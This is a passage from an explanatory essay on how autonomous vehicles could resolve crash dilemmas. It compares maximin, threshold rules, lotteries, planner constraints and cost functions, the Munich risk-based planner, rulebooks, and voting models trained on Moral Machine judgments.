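A policy could keep part of both views by using the risk beforehand to decide whether a company may install the software, and the harm afterwards to decide what the victim's family should receive. The Commission did something similar when it called a death caused by a faulty airbag a wrong even if the manufacturer is not liable. This is a reasonable answer to people who benefited from the rule before it led to their deaths, but the courier's family could reply that she never benefited from it.

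### Protecting the worst-off person

Rawls also asked what people would agree to without knowing their own position, but he thought they would be much more cautious than Harsanyi supposed and would follow a rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst-off person does best. The philosopher Derek Leben applied this rule to vehicles in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival on every path, finds the lowest figure for each path, and picks the path where that figure is highest. If two paths tie, it compares their next-lowest figures, and so on. If all the figures match, it chooses at random.

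Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post on the proposal, gives an example with one passenger and four pedestrians:

| Path | Each pedestrian survives | Passenger survives | Lowest figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the pedestrians | 5% | 99% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve into a wall | 99% | 1% | 1% | 1.03 |

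The algorithm makes the car hit the four pedestrians, because the worst-off person then has a 5% chance of surviving rather than 1%. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 23.8% chance of surviving if the car hit the pedestrians and 79.4% if it swerved. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore have the car swerve. To prefer hitting the pedestrians, she would have to care more about raising the worst position's chance of survival by four percentage points than about anything that happens to her in the other positions.

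The answer also depends on small differences in the chances of survival. If the pedestrians had a 1% chance and the passenger 5%, the car would swerve, although no vehicle could reliably tell such chances apart. If both chances were exactly 1%, the car would compare the second-worst-off person on each path. That person is another pedestrian with a 1% chance if the car brakes and a pedestrian with a 99% chance if it swerves, so it would swerve and save the four. The number of people at risk therefore matters in Leben's proposal only when there is a tie.

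Leben replies that any rule, followed consistently, will sometimes give a counterintuitive answer, which is true but does not make nearly three extra expected deaths easier to accept. He is more persuasive about incentives. The algorithm favours whoever is most likely to die, so a cyclist could in theory gain by not wearing a helmet, but dilemmas are so rare that wearing one will protect her far more often than going without. Another objection is that survival is not all that matters, since young people have more years to lose. Leben says that the algorithm could include expected years of healthy life, but then everyone might have to carry a device that transmitted their score to passing cars. In Europe, the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics would presumably prevent this.

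The proposal looks better in ordinary traffic. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) measures the risk of harm to each person on each path. A utilitarian picks the path with the lowest total risk, while Leben picks the one where the highest individual risk is lowest. If a passenger faces a risk of 10 out of 100 and a cyclist a risk of 80 on one path, and two passengers face a risk of 50 each on another, the utilitarian picks the first path because its total is 90 rather than 100. Leben picks the second because nobody's risk exceeds 50. He predicts that utilitarian software would cause fewer collisions overall and that his own might cause fewer fatal ones. He suggests simulating millions of interactions to find out. The courier would have good reason to prefer his version, since being alone would not count against her.

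### A prohibition that gives way

Another compromise starts with moral rules and considers numbers only when the stakes are high enough. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that a threshold constraint forbids a kind of act only up to a certain point. Theories with such constraints are called threshold deontology or, as the philosopher Tyler Cook prefers, moderate deontology. A vehicle following such a theory might swerve into a bystander to save fifty people but not to save three. This fits the common feeling that killing an innocent person is different from failing to save one, and also that it would be fanatical to let a whole crowd die to avoid killing one person.

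It is difficult to decide where to put the threshold. If it is ten, a lorry with failed brakes must stay on course towards nine people but may swerve towards a bystander if a tenth person joins them, although the tenth life is worth no more than the others. Cook names Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis among the critics of such theories. This problem may trouble a regulator less than a philosopher, since speed limits also draw a sharp line where the danger rises gradually.

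Uncertainty makes the threshold harder to apply. Suppose that twenty people are in the lorry's path and each has a 40% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is eight, which is below the threshold, but if the chances are independent, there is still about a one in four chance that ten or more people will die. The regulator would have to specify whether the rule depends on the expected number of deaths or on the probability of reaching the threshold.

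On most streets, a crash dilemma will involve only a few people, so a threshold of ten would work almost like an absolute prohibition, and a threshold of two or three almost like harm minimisation. In the Osnabrück experiments, most participants mounted the pavement to save just two men. The Constitutional Court, by contrast, set no number of people on the ground that would have allowed the state to shoot down the airliner, so the court might strike down a German law with a threshold. Prior agreement could at least make the number less arbitrary. The threshold would be the number at which people would rather give up the guarantee of a safe pavement than bear the extra risk of keeping it, and researchers could use a survey to find it.

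### Leaving it to chance

Tossing a coin respects everyone's claim equally and removes the courier's disadvantage, because her chance of survival no longer depends on how often she is alone. A weighted lottery is a compromise that picks one of the four people at random and has the vehicle spare that person's side, which gives the group of three a three-in-four chance of being spared.

| Policy | Risk with equal chances of each place | Courier's risk | Expected deaths |
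|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the three | 75% | 30% | 3 |
| Hit the one | 25% | 70% | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Weighted lottery | 37.5% | 60% | 1.5 |

Many people like the idea of minimising harm. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports three studies with 935 participants in Germany and the United States. In the German studies, students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task, and then some of them had to cancel one person's pay, cancel two people's pay, or let a computer choose between these with equal probability. When the decision was hypothetical, 55.8% of 52 students cancelled one person's pay and 34.6% chose the random draw, compared with 48% and 46% of 50 students when it was real. The researchers think that real consequences make random choice more attractive, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due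 to chance.

The students who chose the draw knew they would be told whom they had harmed, so they could not have chosen it to avoid finding out. In the second study, 72 other students divided 100 points between the three decisions according to how moral they were. Half of them gave the most points to the random draw, and 45.8% gave the most to cancelling one person's pay. Bodenschatz and colleagues infer that people choose the draw for moral reasons rather than to avoid deciding. The ratings make this plausible, but they came from different people, so they cannot show what the original students were thinking.

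Only part of the third study was about driving. In that part, 389 Americans considered an empty automated car that had to kill either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. Of these participants, 67.6% chose to kill the one pedestrian and 30.6% wanted the car to choose at random. Another 372 Americans considered an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. In this group, 51.1% preferred a random choice, perhaps because it was unclear which decision would do more good. The overall figure of 41.4% in favour of randomising combines all these answers, so 30.6% is a better guide to opinions about cars. Support for randomising might be even lower if the car could save five people instead of two. None of the participants imagined being at risk themselves, so the studies do not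 show what people would agree to as potential victims.

The table shows that tossing a coin doubles the expected deaths compared with hitting the one person. A coin toss can also do worse than both harm minimisation and a strict rule. If one person is in the lane and three are on the pavement, under both approaches the vehicle stays in its lane, but with a coin toss it would hit the three half the time. Random choice therefore makes sense only among people who are already in danger.

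Predictability is the other problem. A pedestrian who sees a car sliding towards her has a better chance of jumping clear if she can guess which way it will go. Hübner and White argue that fixed limits, such as never swerving into a neighbouring lane, make a vehicle's movements easier to anticipate than complicated cost-benefit calculations would. They do not discuss random choice, but it would be even harder to anticipate. Bodenschatz and colleagues note that outsiders can inspect a program to verify that its draw was fair, whereas a person tossing a coin may cheat. Such an inspection would reassure a court afterwards, but it would not help the pedestrian predict the car's path.

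If the two groups are the same size and everyone is already in the vehicle's path, choosing at random causes no extra deaths on average. This applies, for example, when a vehicle must hit either a child or an adult in front of it and may not consider their ages. Braking without changing course would be just as impartial about age, and both people could see where the car was going.

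## Combining rules and harm minimisation in a motion planner

An engineer who wants to combine harm minimisation on the road with a ban on swerving onto the pavement has to express both in the motion planner, which selects the vehicle's path. Engineers have had the tools for this for years, but choosing the numbers that go into them is harder.

### How a planner selects a path

A path is a plan for the vehicle's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds, so braking in the lane and continuing in the lane at full speed are different paths. A typical planner generates many paths, discards those that break a requirement, and scores the rest to select one. The vehicle follows the selected path for one short step, and then the planner starts again with new sensor data. If a pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb, the vehicle can abandon a swerve it has just begun.

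Moral rules can enter when the planner discards paths and when it scores them. The planner discards any path that breaks a hard constraint, however well it would otherwise score. It then scores each remaining path with a cost function and picks the path with the lowest score. How the planner generates paths also matters, because a planner that generates only paths inside the lane will never choose one that mounts the pavement, whatever its cost function contains.

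### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) compared cost functions to utilitarian reasoning and constraints to deontological rules. A planner uses a cost function to add up the effects of each option and select the best result, but it cannot violate a constraint in exchange for an advantage elsewhere.

Gerdes and Thornton's chapter describes a simple cost function with two parts. One grows as the car strays from its intended line, and the other as the steering wheel moves more sharply. If an engineer increases the weight on steering, the car drives more gently but strays further. An engineer could also add a cost for hitting a pedestrian and make it a million times larger than the cost of a sharp turn. However, such extreme weights can make the calculation unstable and produce violent manoeuvres, and they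 obscure the fact that avoiding the pedestrian comes first. Gerdes and Thornton think it clearer to forbid every path that hits someone, as long as another path exists.

They also doubted that a cost function alone could handle crashes, because a vehicle would need to know a great deal about everyone nearby to predict their injuries. Accurate predictions could even do damage. They cite Noah Goodall's example of a car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive. If cars did this regularly, they would discourage people from wearing helmets. Gerdes and Thornton therefore proposed three ranked rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that mention collisions rather than harm:

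1. The vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless it would otherwise break rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless it would otherwise break rule 1 or 2.

The software only has to sort objects into categories, which Gerdes and Thornton thought existing sensors could do, though with some mistakes. They accepted that the rules would sometimes produce a worse outcome, such as when a vehicle causes major property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

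Under these rules, the vehicle that rounds a bend and finds three pedestrians in its lane would hit the concrete barrier, because the barrier is only an object. It would do so even if the impact were certain to kill the passenger. Without the barrier, hitting the three pedestrians and hitting the woman on the pavement would both break rule 1, and the rules do not rank one violation above the other. The German commission's code had a similar gap, although it at least protected uninvolved people.

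Gerdes and Thornton preferred to treat traffic laws as costs, since human drivers routinely balance these laws against other aims. They simulated a car that finds its lane blocked. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and became an obstacle itself. When crossing a boundary only added a cost, it drove around through the opposite lane or along the shoulder, whichever had the lower cost. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with an automated vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Thornton used virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, to help set the weights. In the earlier chapter, she and Gerdes had suggested that an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, and an automated ambulance might keep further away from pedestrians.

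Gerdes has since become stricter about traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he accepts a vehicle breaking the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. The vehicle could therefore cross an empty opposite lane to avoid hitting a cyclist, but it would have to wait behind a broken-down van, as the simulated car did with hard constraints.

### Three paths and their risks

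Suppose the planner in the vehicle at the bend estimates everyone's risk on a scale from 0 to 1. If the vehicle brakes in its lane, each of the three pedestrians has a risk of 0.3.

| Path | Who is at risk | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | Three pedestrians, 0.3 each | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | One woman, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hit the barrier | The passenger, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

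A planner that minimises total risk selects the barrier. A planner that protects the worst-off person, as Leben proposed, selects braking, because nobody's risk then exceeds 0.3. If the engineer adds a hard constraint that nobody's risk may exceed 0.5, the planner can no longer select the pavement, but it still needs the cost function to choose between braking and the barrier.

The cap makes no difference here, because neither cost function would select the pavement. It would matter if there were no barrier, since a planner that minimises total risk would then swerve towards the woman. But the cap protects her only because her risk is high. If her risk were 0.45, the planner would swerve towards her, although she is just as uninvolved. A rule that protects uninvolved people would have to exclude any path that noticeably increases the risk to someone who would otherwise be safe.

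An engineer can also combine the two cost functions. Let *w* be the weight on total risk and 1 − *w* the weight on the highest individual risk. Braking then scores 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*), or 0.3 + 0.6*w*, and the barrier scores 0.45 whatever the weight. The planner chooses the lower score, so it brakes if *w* is below 0.25. At *w* = 1 it follows a utilitarian policy, and at *w* = 0 it follows Leben's first step. In between, it follows a compromise that no moral theory specifically supports, and changing *w* from 0.24 to 0.26 moves the danger from the three pedestrians to the passenger.

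### A planner with five principles

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) presented a complete planner with open-source code, built at the Technical University of Munich. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. The planner combines five principles: reducing total risk, treating people equally, giving priority to the worst-off, considering responsibility, and limiting the risk that a path may impose. In a 2021 paper, Geisslinger and others had proposed a cost function that included the first three.

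The planner first generates possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. It estimates the probability using a neural network that predicts where each road user is likely to go and how uncertain that prediction is. Probability and harm both change along a path, so the planner uses the highest value their product reaches.

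The harm scale runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the probability of at least a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated this probability from American crash records, with separate formulas for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The main input is how much a collision changes each party's speed, which depends on both masses. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 36, or about 34 km/h, while the car's changes by less than 2 km/h. The angle and location of the impact also matter.

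Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Leaving this open still involves a moral judgment, because a scale based on serious injuries or worse cannot fully separate a death from a bad fracture. The German act ranks life above health, so a planner for German roads would need to estimate deaths and injuries separately.

Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity and keeps only those at the highest level available. It applies the cap on acceptable risk at this step. If overtaking two cyclists would exceed the cap, for example, the vehicle stays behind them. The cap cannot be zero, because every path carries some risk and the vehicle would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues did not set a value for it, and think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

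The planner then scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination if they are fully valid, and on risk alone if they are not. The example of the bend illustrates three of the terms in its risk score. Suppose that braking gives each pedestrian a 50% chance of being hit with a harm of 0.6, that swerving gives the woman a 75% chance of being hit with a harm of 0.8, and that the car is certain to hit the barrier, with a harm of 0.45 to the passenger. These figures give the five people involved the same risks as before.

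| Term | How the planner calculates it | Brake | Pavement | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | Sum of all risks, divided by the number of people | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Equality | Average difference in risk between any two people | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Worst-off | Greatest harm that anyone could suffer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Sum with equal weights | | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.72 |

The barrier has the lowest sum. It also has the best score for the worst-off person, whereas Leben's rule selects braking. Leben compares people's risks, but this planner compares the harm they would suffer if the vehicle hit them, so it ignores the pedestrians' even chance of escaping. Geisslinger and colleagues separated severity from probability so that a small chance of a terrible injury would not disappear in the average. An optional exponent can reduce this term's influence.

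The fourth term, responsibility, subtracts part of the risk to road users who helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. If the three pedestrians were crossing on red and the software set their responsibility at 0.6, it would count only 40% of their total risk, or 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is less than the passenger's 0.45, so total risk alone would now select braking. Many people in the surveys gave similar weight to red lights. The planner also assigns people in motor vehicles a small amount of responsibility based on the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. A driver who runs into the car in front is responsible because she had more options for avoiding the crash.

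Responsibility never reaches 1, since the planner would then ignore the person's safety completely. Geisslinger and colleagues also wanted the vehicle never to gain from endangering someone responsible. This works only if the software divides the reduction for responsibility by the number of people, as it does with total risk. Their formula as printed omits that division, so with five people and a responsibility of 0.6, the total-risk and responsibility terms together would reward the vehicle for increasing the danger to a jaywalker.

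### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard planner that did not consider risk. The ethical planner gave equal weight to four of its five principles. It left out the fifth, responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the vehicle.

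Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the researchers compared the 100 highest. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people to clearly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated accidents broadly matched the risk estimates, except that total harm to people outside the vehicle was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They may be right, but the planner's main benefit appeared in its own risk estimates and not clearly in the simulated injuries.

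Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that such estimates are incomplete because they rely on the vehicle's own information. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have an exact planned path, but the other driver doesn't know what it is. They therefore added the risk as each of the other road users would perceive it, given their uncertainty about the vehicle's next move. They simulated 683 scenarios with planners that minimised the vehicle's own risk, everyone else's, or the average of the two.

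Compared with minimising only the vehicle's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by between 7.5% and 8.7% but lowered the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4% and 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk had the worst overall result, because it put the vehicle itself in so much danger. At a merge, the planner that used the average took a narrow gap when other road users could easily anticipate the vehicle's movements and waited for a wider one when they could not.

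These results are also about estimated risk rather than injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues assigned the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since good models of it do not yet exist, and their simulated drivers did not react either. They are right that the Munich planner does not account for what other people can see. Their claim that it also does not account for differences in how badly a collision hurts each side seems mistaken, because its harm formula assigns a pedestrian a far larger change of speed than the car that hits her.

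### When every path breaks a constraint

If the cap in the three-path example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, braking, the pavement and the barrier would all exceed it. Because the vehicle must still take one of these paths, the Munich planner moves down to the next level of validity and selects the path with the lowest risk score, so the cap no longer affects the choice.

Gerdes and Thornton describe a common alternative called a slack variable. The constraint holds as long as some path satisfies it. If none does, the software replaces the constraint with a very high cost for breaking it and selects the path that breaks it least. They call this a hybrid framework, because the vehicle follows deontological rules until it reaches a dilemma and then compares costs.

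But the engineer has to define what breaking a rule "least" means. With a cap of 0.25, braking exceeds it by 0.05 for each of three people, or 0.15 in total, and the barrier exceeds it by 0.20 for one person. Software that adds up the excess selects braking, but software that counts the people above the cap ranks braking worst, because braking puts three people above it and each of the other paths puts only one. Lowering the cap to 0.20 also changes the answer, because the total excess becomes 0.30 for braking and 0.25 for the barrier. Adding up the excess is unlikely to satisfy opponents of offsetting lives, because it sums risks across people in the situations they care about.

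This problem affects some rules much more than others. Sometimes no path satisfies the rule "do not hit a pedestrian", because the vehicle cannot control whether a collision is avoidable. But a vehicle on the road can nearly always satisfy the rule "do not swerve towards someone on the pavement" by braking in its lane. An engineer can therefore make this second rule a hard constraint, expect the planner to still find a path, and let the cost function choose among the paths that remain. People might agree on this rule in advance, and it still applies in a crash dilemma.

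In *Enter Technico*, a review of a book by Paulo and Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) goes further, arguing that vehicles should by default brake rather than swerve in every crash. He thinks recommendations based on thought experiments are poorly suited to real engineering, and that people overestimate what vehicles can do outside the conditions they were designed for. His default would be simple to program and inspect as a hard constraint. In the example, however, it would also rule out swerving into the barrier, so the three pedestrians would bear a total risk of 0.9 when the passenger could have borne 0.45. If hitting the barrier would injure the passenger while braking would endanger the pedestrians' lives, the German act favours swerving.

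The constraint on pavements also needs a numerical limit, because every swerve, even one within the lane, slightly changes the risk to people nearby. A vehicle that could never add any risk to someone on the pavement might be unable to steer around a pothole, while a permitted increase of 0.1 would let it aim quite close to that person. An engineer might set the limit at roughly the risk that ordinary driving already imposes on people beside the road, which would allow normal steering but rule out an emergency swerve at someone standing there.

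### Ranking the rules

Besides using constraints and costs, a planner can rank its rules and consider a lower one only when the higher ones do not determine the choice. The German act ranks life above property in this way.

Wongpiromsarn (2026) develops a general version, called a rulebook, in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*. Each rule is a function that scores a path 0 for full compliance and higher for worse violations. The designer can rank one rule strictly above another, rank them equally, or leave them incomparable. A path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule. The resulting order has no cycles, unlike the majorities in Condorcet's voting problem.

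Wongpiromsarn describes ordinary weighted planners as a case where all rules have equal rank. But when two equally ranked rules conflict, the definition of a rulebook leaves the paths incomparable, so somebody still has to supply the weights. Treating the paths as incomparable may be the most accurate way to represent the views of the German commission, which did not rank the passenger's life against those of children playing in the road. The vehicle would still need a way to choose, such as braking in its lane by default.

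Strict priority creates a problem in everyday traffic. Suppose one path gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.0001 and a cyclist a risk of 0.2, while another gives the pedestrian 0.0002 and the cyclist none. If the pedestrian's safety had strict priority, the vehicle would choose the first path and endanger the cyclist to reduce the pedestrian's risk by only 0.0001. Wongpiromsarn solves this by giving each rule a threshold and counting only the risk above it. With a threshold of 0.001, both paths comply fully with the rule about the pedestrian, so the vehicle chooses the second path because it is safer for the cyclist.

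The designer must also choose how to turn an uncertain outcome into one number. For example, a path might have a 5% chance of a collision that causes a harm of 0.8 and a 95% chance of no harm.

| Measure of risk | Score |
|---|---|
| The harm that 90% of outcomes do not exceed | 0 |
| Average harm | 0.04 |
| Average harm in the worst 10% of outcomes | 0.40 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.80 |

If the threshold is 0.1, the path is safe by the first two measures and unsafe by the others. Two manufacturers using different measures could therefore adopt the same rulebook and threshold but build cars that treat pedestrians very differently. A regulator who specified only the ranking would leave much of the decision to the manufacturers.

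Rulebooks make the choice of path easier to explain afterwards. Wongpiromsarn shows that any path that would have done better than the selected one on some rule would have done worse on another rule that ranks no lower. An investigator could identify that rule, which is more informative than knowing that the path's total cost was 0.72 rather than 0.96. A regulator could also write the rulebook for judging what a vehicle did, and a manufacturer could add risk measures to it for planning.

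Engineers are still working out how to run ranked rules on a moving vehicle. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) looks for paths that violate strictly ranked requirements as little as possible. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) arranges slack variables in tiers by rule priority. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies risk-aware rulebooks to vehicle control.

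### Objections to the Munich planner

Soon after the Munich planner was published, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised it in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in some scenarios. Researchers in Delft summarise the criticism as a lack of transparency about how the principles were selected, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and whether its decisions match what the law and society expect.

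Such a conflict is easy to construct. Suppose two people face risks of 0.2 and 0.4 on one path, and both face a risk of 0.4 on another. The second path makes one person worse off and nobody better off. But the first path's penalties are 0.3 for average risk and 0.2 for inequality, a total of 0.5, while the second's are 0.4 and 0, a total of 0.4. If the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, a planner that weights these factors equally selects the second. It increases one person's risk only to make the risks equal, which hardly anyone who cares about fairness on the road would want.

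Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence either, so an engineer who set them all to 1 to stay neutral would heavily favour one principle. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit and would suffer a harm of 0.6. Her risk is 0.00006, but the term for the worst-off person leaves out the probability and is 0.6, which is 10,000 times as large. In ordinary driving, this term could easily outweigh the others. The exponent is meant to correct for this, but here it would have to be about 19 to make the two numbers equal.

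Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper contains part of one. They argue that no single principle is enough, that the weights should come from a social consensus, and that users should have some choice because different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different weights. This answers the complaint about how the planner resolves conflicts only if the public can understand what a weight does. Someone asked to choose between equality weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would not know that the larger one could expose a pedestrian to danger without benefiting anyone. Showing people pairs of paths, and who bears the risk in each, would work better. Letting users set their own weights would also bring back the problem that owners tend to favour themselves.

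### Whether severity estimates bring age back in

The Munich harm model leaves out age, sex and quality of life, in keeping with the legal ban on using personal characteristics. Its formula for pedestrians therefore gives the same harm estimate for an old man and a young one in the same collision, and presumably underestimates the harm to the old man. Complying with the rule makes the planner's harm minimisation somewhat less accurate.

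Age can still affect the result through other inputs to the formula, such as the mass of each party. If the 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 25 kg child at 36 km/h, the child's speed changes by 35.4 km/h, compared with 34.3 km/h for a 75 kg adult. A planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would give the child slightly more protection. An engineer can remove this small effect by using one standard mass for all pedestrians.

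The estimated probability of a collision is harder to deal with. A person who walks at 1.4 metres per second crosses a three-metre lane in just over two seconds, while someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs nearly four. A network that predicts people's movements will learn this difference from how they move, without any information about their age. In a crash dilemma, the slower walker is more likely to be hit, so the planner will tend to steer towards the faster one, who is usually younger. Banning the use of walking speed would be strange, because it is the best evidence of where someone will be. A test with stationary dummies of different sizes would miss the effect, so an authority that wanted to measure it would have to move the dummies at different speeds.

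*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) describes a planner for situations in which the vehicle cannot meet all its requirements. The planner calculates the risk to each road user from the probability of a collision, its severity and, as a separate factor, the person's vulnerability, meaning their susceptibility to injury. Setting vulnerability by whether someone is walking, cycling or sitting in a car fits the most natural reading of the European regulation, but if an engineer sets it by how frail a pedestrian looks, it becomes an estimate of age and health. The same formula can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how the vulnerability value was chosen, which an inspector would have to find out.

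### Checking a planner against people's reasons

Researchers at Delft University of Technology instead use a second piece of software to monitor the planner. Their approach is based on meaningful human control, which requires a vehicle's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts what those reasons were and sorted the answers into 13 categories. They also showed the experts a video of an automated vehicle stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, with the opposite lane empty and a passenger in a hurry. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules.

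*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these reasons into scores between 0 and 1. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close or follows her for too long. The driver's score falls when he waits too long behind her, and a policymaker's falls when the car crosses into the opposite lane. Each person has a minimum acceptable score, and if the planned path scores below it, the supervisor makes the planner search for another. In simulations, this led the vehicle to reconsider paths that no longer matched people's reasons.

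The minimum scores work like constraints, so the planner need not trade the cyclist's safety against the driver's impatience. But the supervisor only triggers a new search. If the cyclist's minimum requires the car to keep its distance and the policymaker's requires it to stay in its lane, the driver's score may stay too low however many times the planner searches.

A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), compares four responses to the cyclist: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind her. It rates each response by a weighted sum of the three people's scores. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but other paths came out on top when the weights changed.

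That result is worrying for the cyclist, and it arises partly because the formulas average each score over the whole manoeuvre, while the dangerous part of overtaking lasts only a moment. If her score fell to 0.5 for one second and was 1 for the other 19, the average would still be 0.975. The Munich planner avoids this by using the highest risk at any point on the path.

How fast each score falls is another moral choice. If the software measures distance in metres and time in seconds, the policymaker's score drops to about 0.82 when the car is one metre over the line, whereas the driver's drops to 0.37 after he has waited five seconds beyond his limit. Five extra seconds of waiting therefore count for much more than a metre on the wrong side of a double line. The researchers chose these rates as examples, and anyone can adjust them.

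To keep designers from ignoring anyone, Suryana and colleagues multiply the total by a balance factor that shrinks as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. But for any given set of weights, the factor is the same for all four paths, so it cannot change which one scores highest. A designer can use it to spot lopsided weights, but it does not protect the cyclist from a close pass when everyone's weight is equal. Requiring a minimum score for her at every moment would protect her more directly. *The Ethical Decision Head* learns most of its reward from people's judgments instead of using hand-written scores.

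## Training vehicle choices on human judgments

Every planner described so far depends on weights that somebody has to choose. A developer can infer these weights by repeatedly asking people which of two outcomes is worse, then using software to find the weights that best predict their answers.

### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to decide what a vehicle should do in new dilemmas. They fitted a separate model to each visitor's choices, then combined the models into one that made the decisions.

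In these models, an outcome is a list of 23 numbers, most of which count characters of a given type. Each voter's model gives every number a weight, and the weighted sum is the outcome's utility for that voter. If two utilities differ by *d*, the voter picks the outcome with the higher utility with probability Φ(*d*), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. Suppose a voter's model subtracts 0.5 for each death and another 0.3 if the victim is a child. The deaths of two adults then score −1.0 and the death of one child −0.8. The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts a chance of Φ(0.2), or about 58%, that this voter would spare the two adults.

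Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged each weight over all the voters. In a dilemma, the vehicle picks the option with the highest utility under these averages. They proved that, for models of this kind, most familiar voting rules would select the same option, so there is no need to choose among them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of when one option beats another. It also warns against letting voters gain by lying or voting several times, which is a real concern with an open website.

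However, the proof starts from the averaged model, and averaging can overrule most of the voters. Suppose two voters prefer outcome A by 0.2 each and a third prefers B by 1.0. The average is (0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0)/3 = −0.2, so the vehicle chooses B even though two of the three voters prefer A. In these models, a large difference means that a voter answers consistently, not necessarily that the voter cares more, so a minority can outweigh a majority whose answers are less consistent.

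In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model's choice matched the result of a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This tests whether averaging can replace the vote, not whether the individual models describe real people. In simulations with known preferences, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% when fitted to 100. Moral Machine visitors made about 14 comparisons each. Noothigattu and colleagues point to a later project on distributing donated food, which questioned a few dozen people involved in the work. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A regulator could question a small group of cyclists, bus passengers and drivers in the same depth.

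Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote as a last resort, for cases where the vehicle cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. They also questioned, with good reason, whether sex and profession should be inputs. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network that correctly predicted 77% of Moral Machine choices excluded from its training data. They then generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how each character's presence changed the probability that the network would spare a group, allowing for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 12 percentage points and a girl by 9. A homeless person lowered it by 4, a cat by 5, an old woman by 6 and a criminal by 10. A vehicle that followed this network would break the German and European bans on weighting people by personal characteristics.

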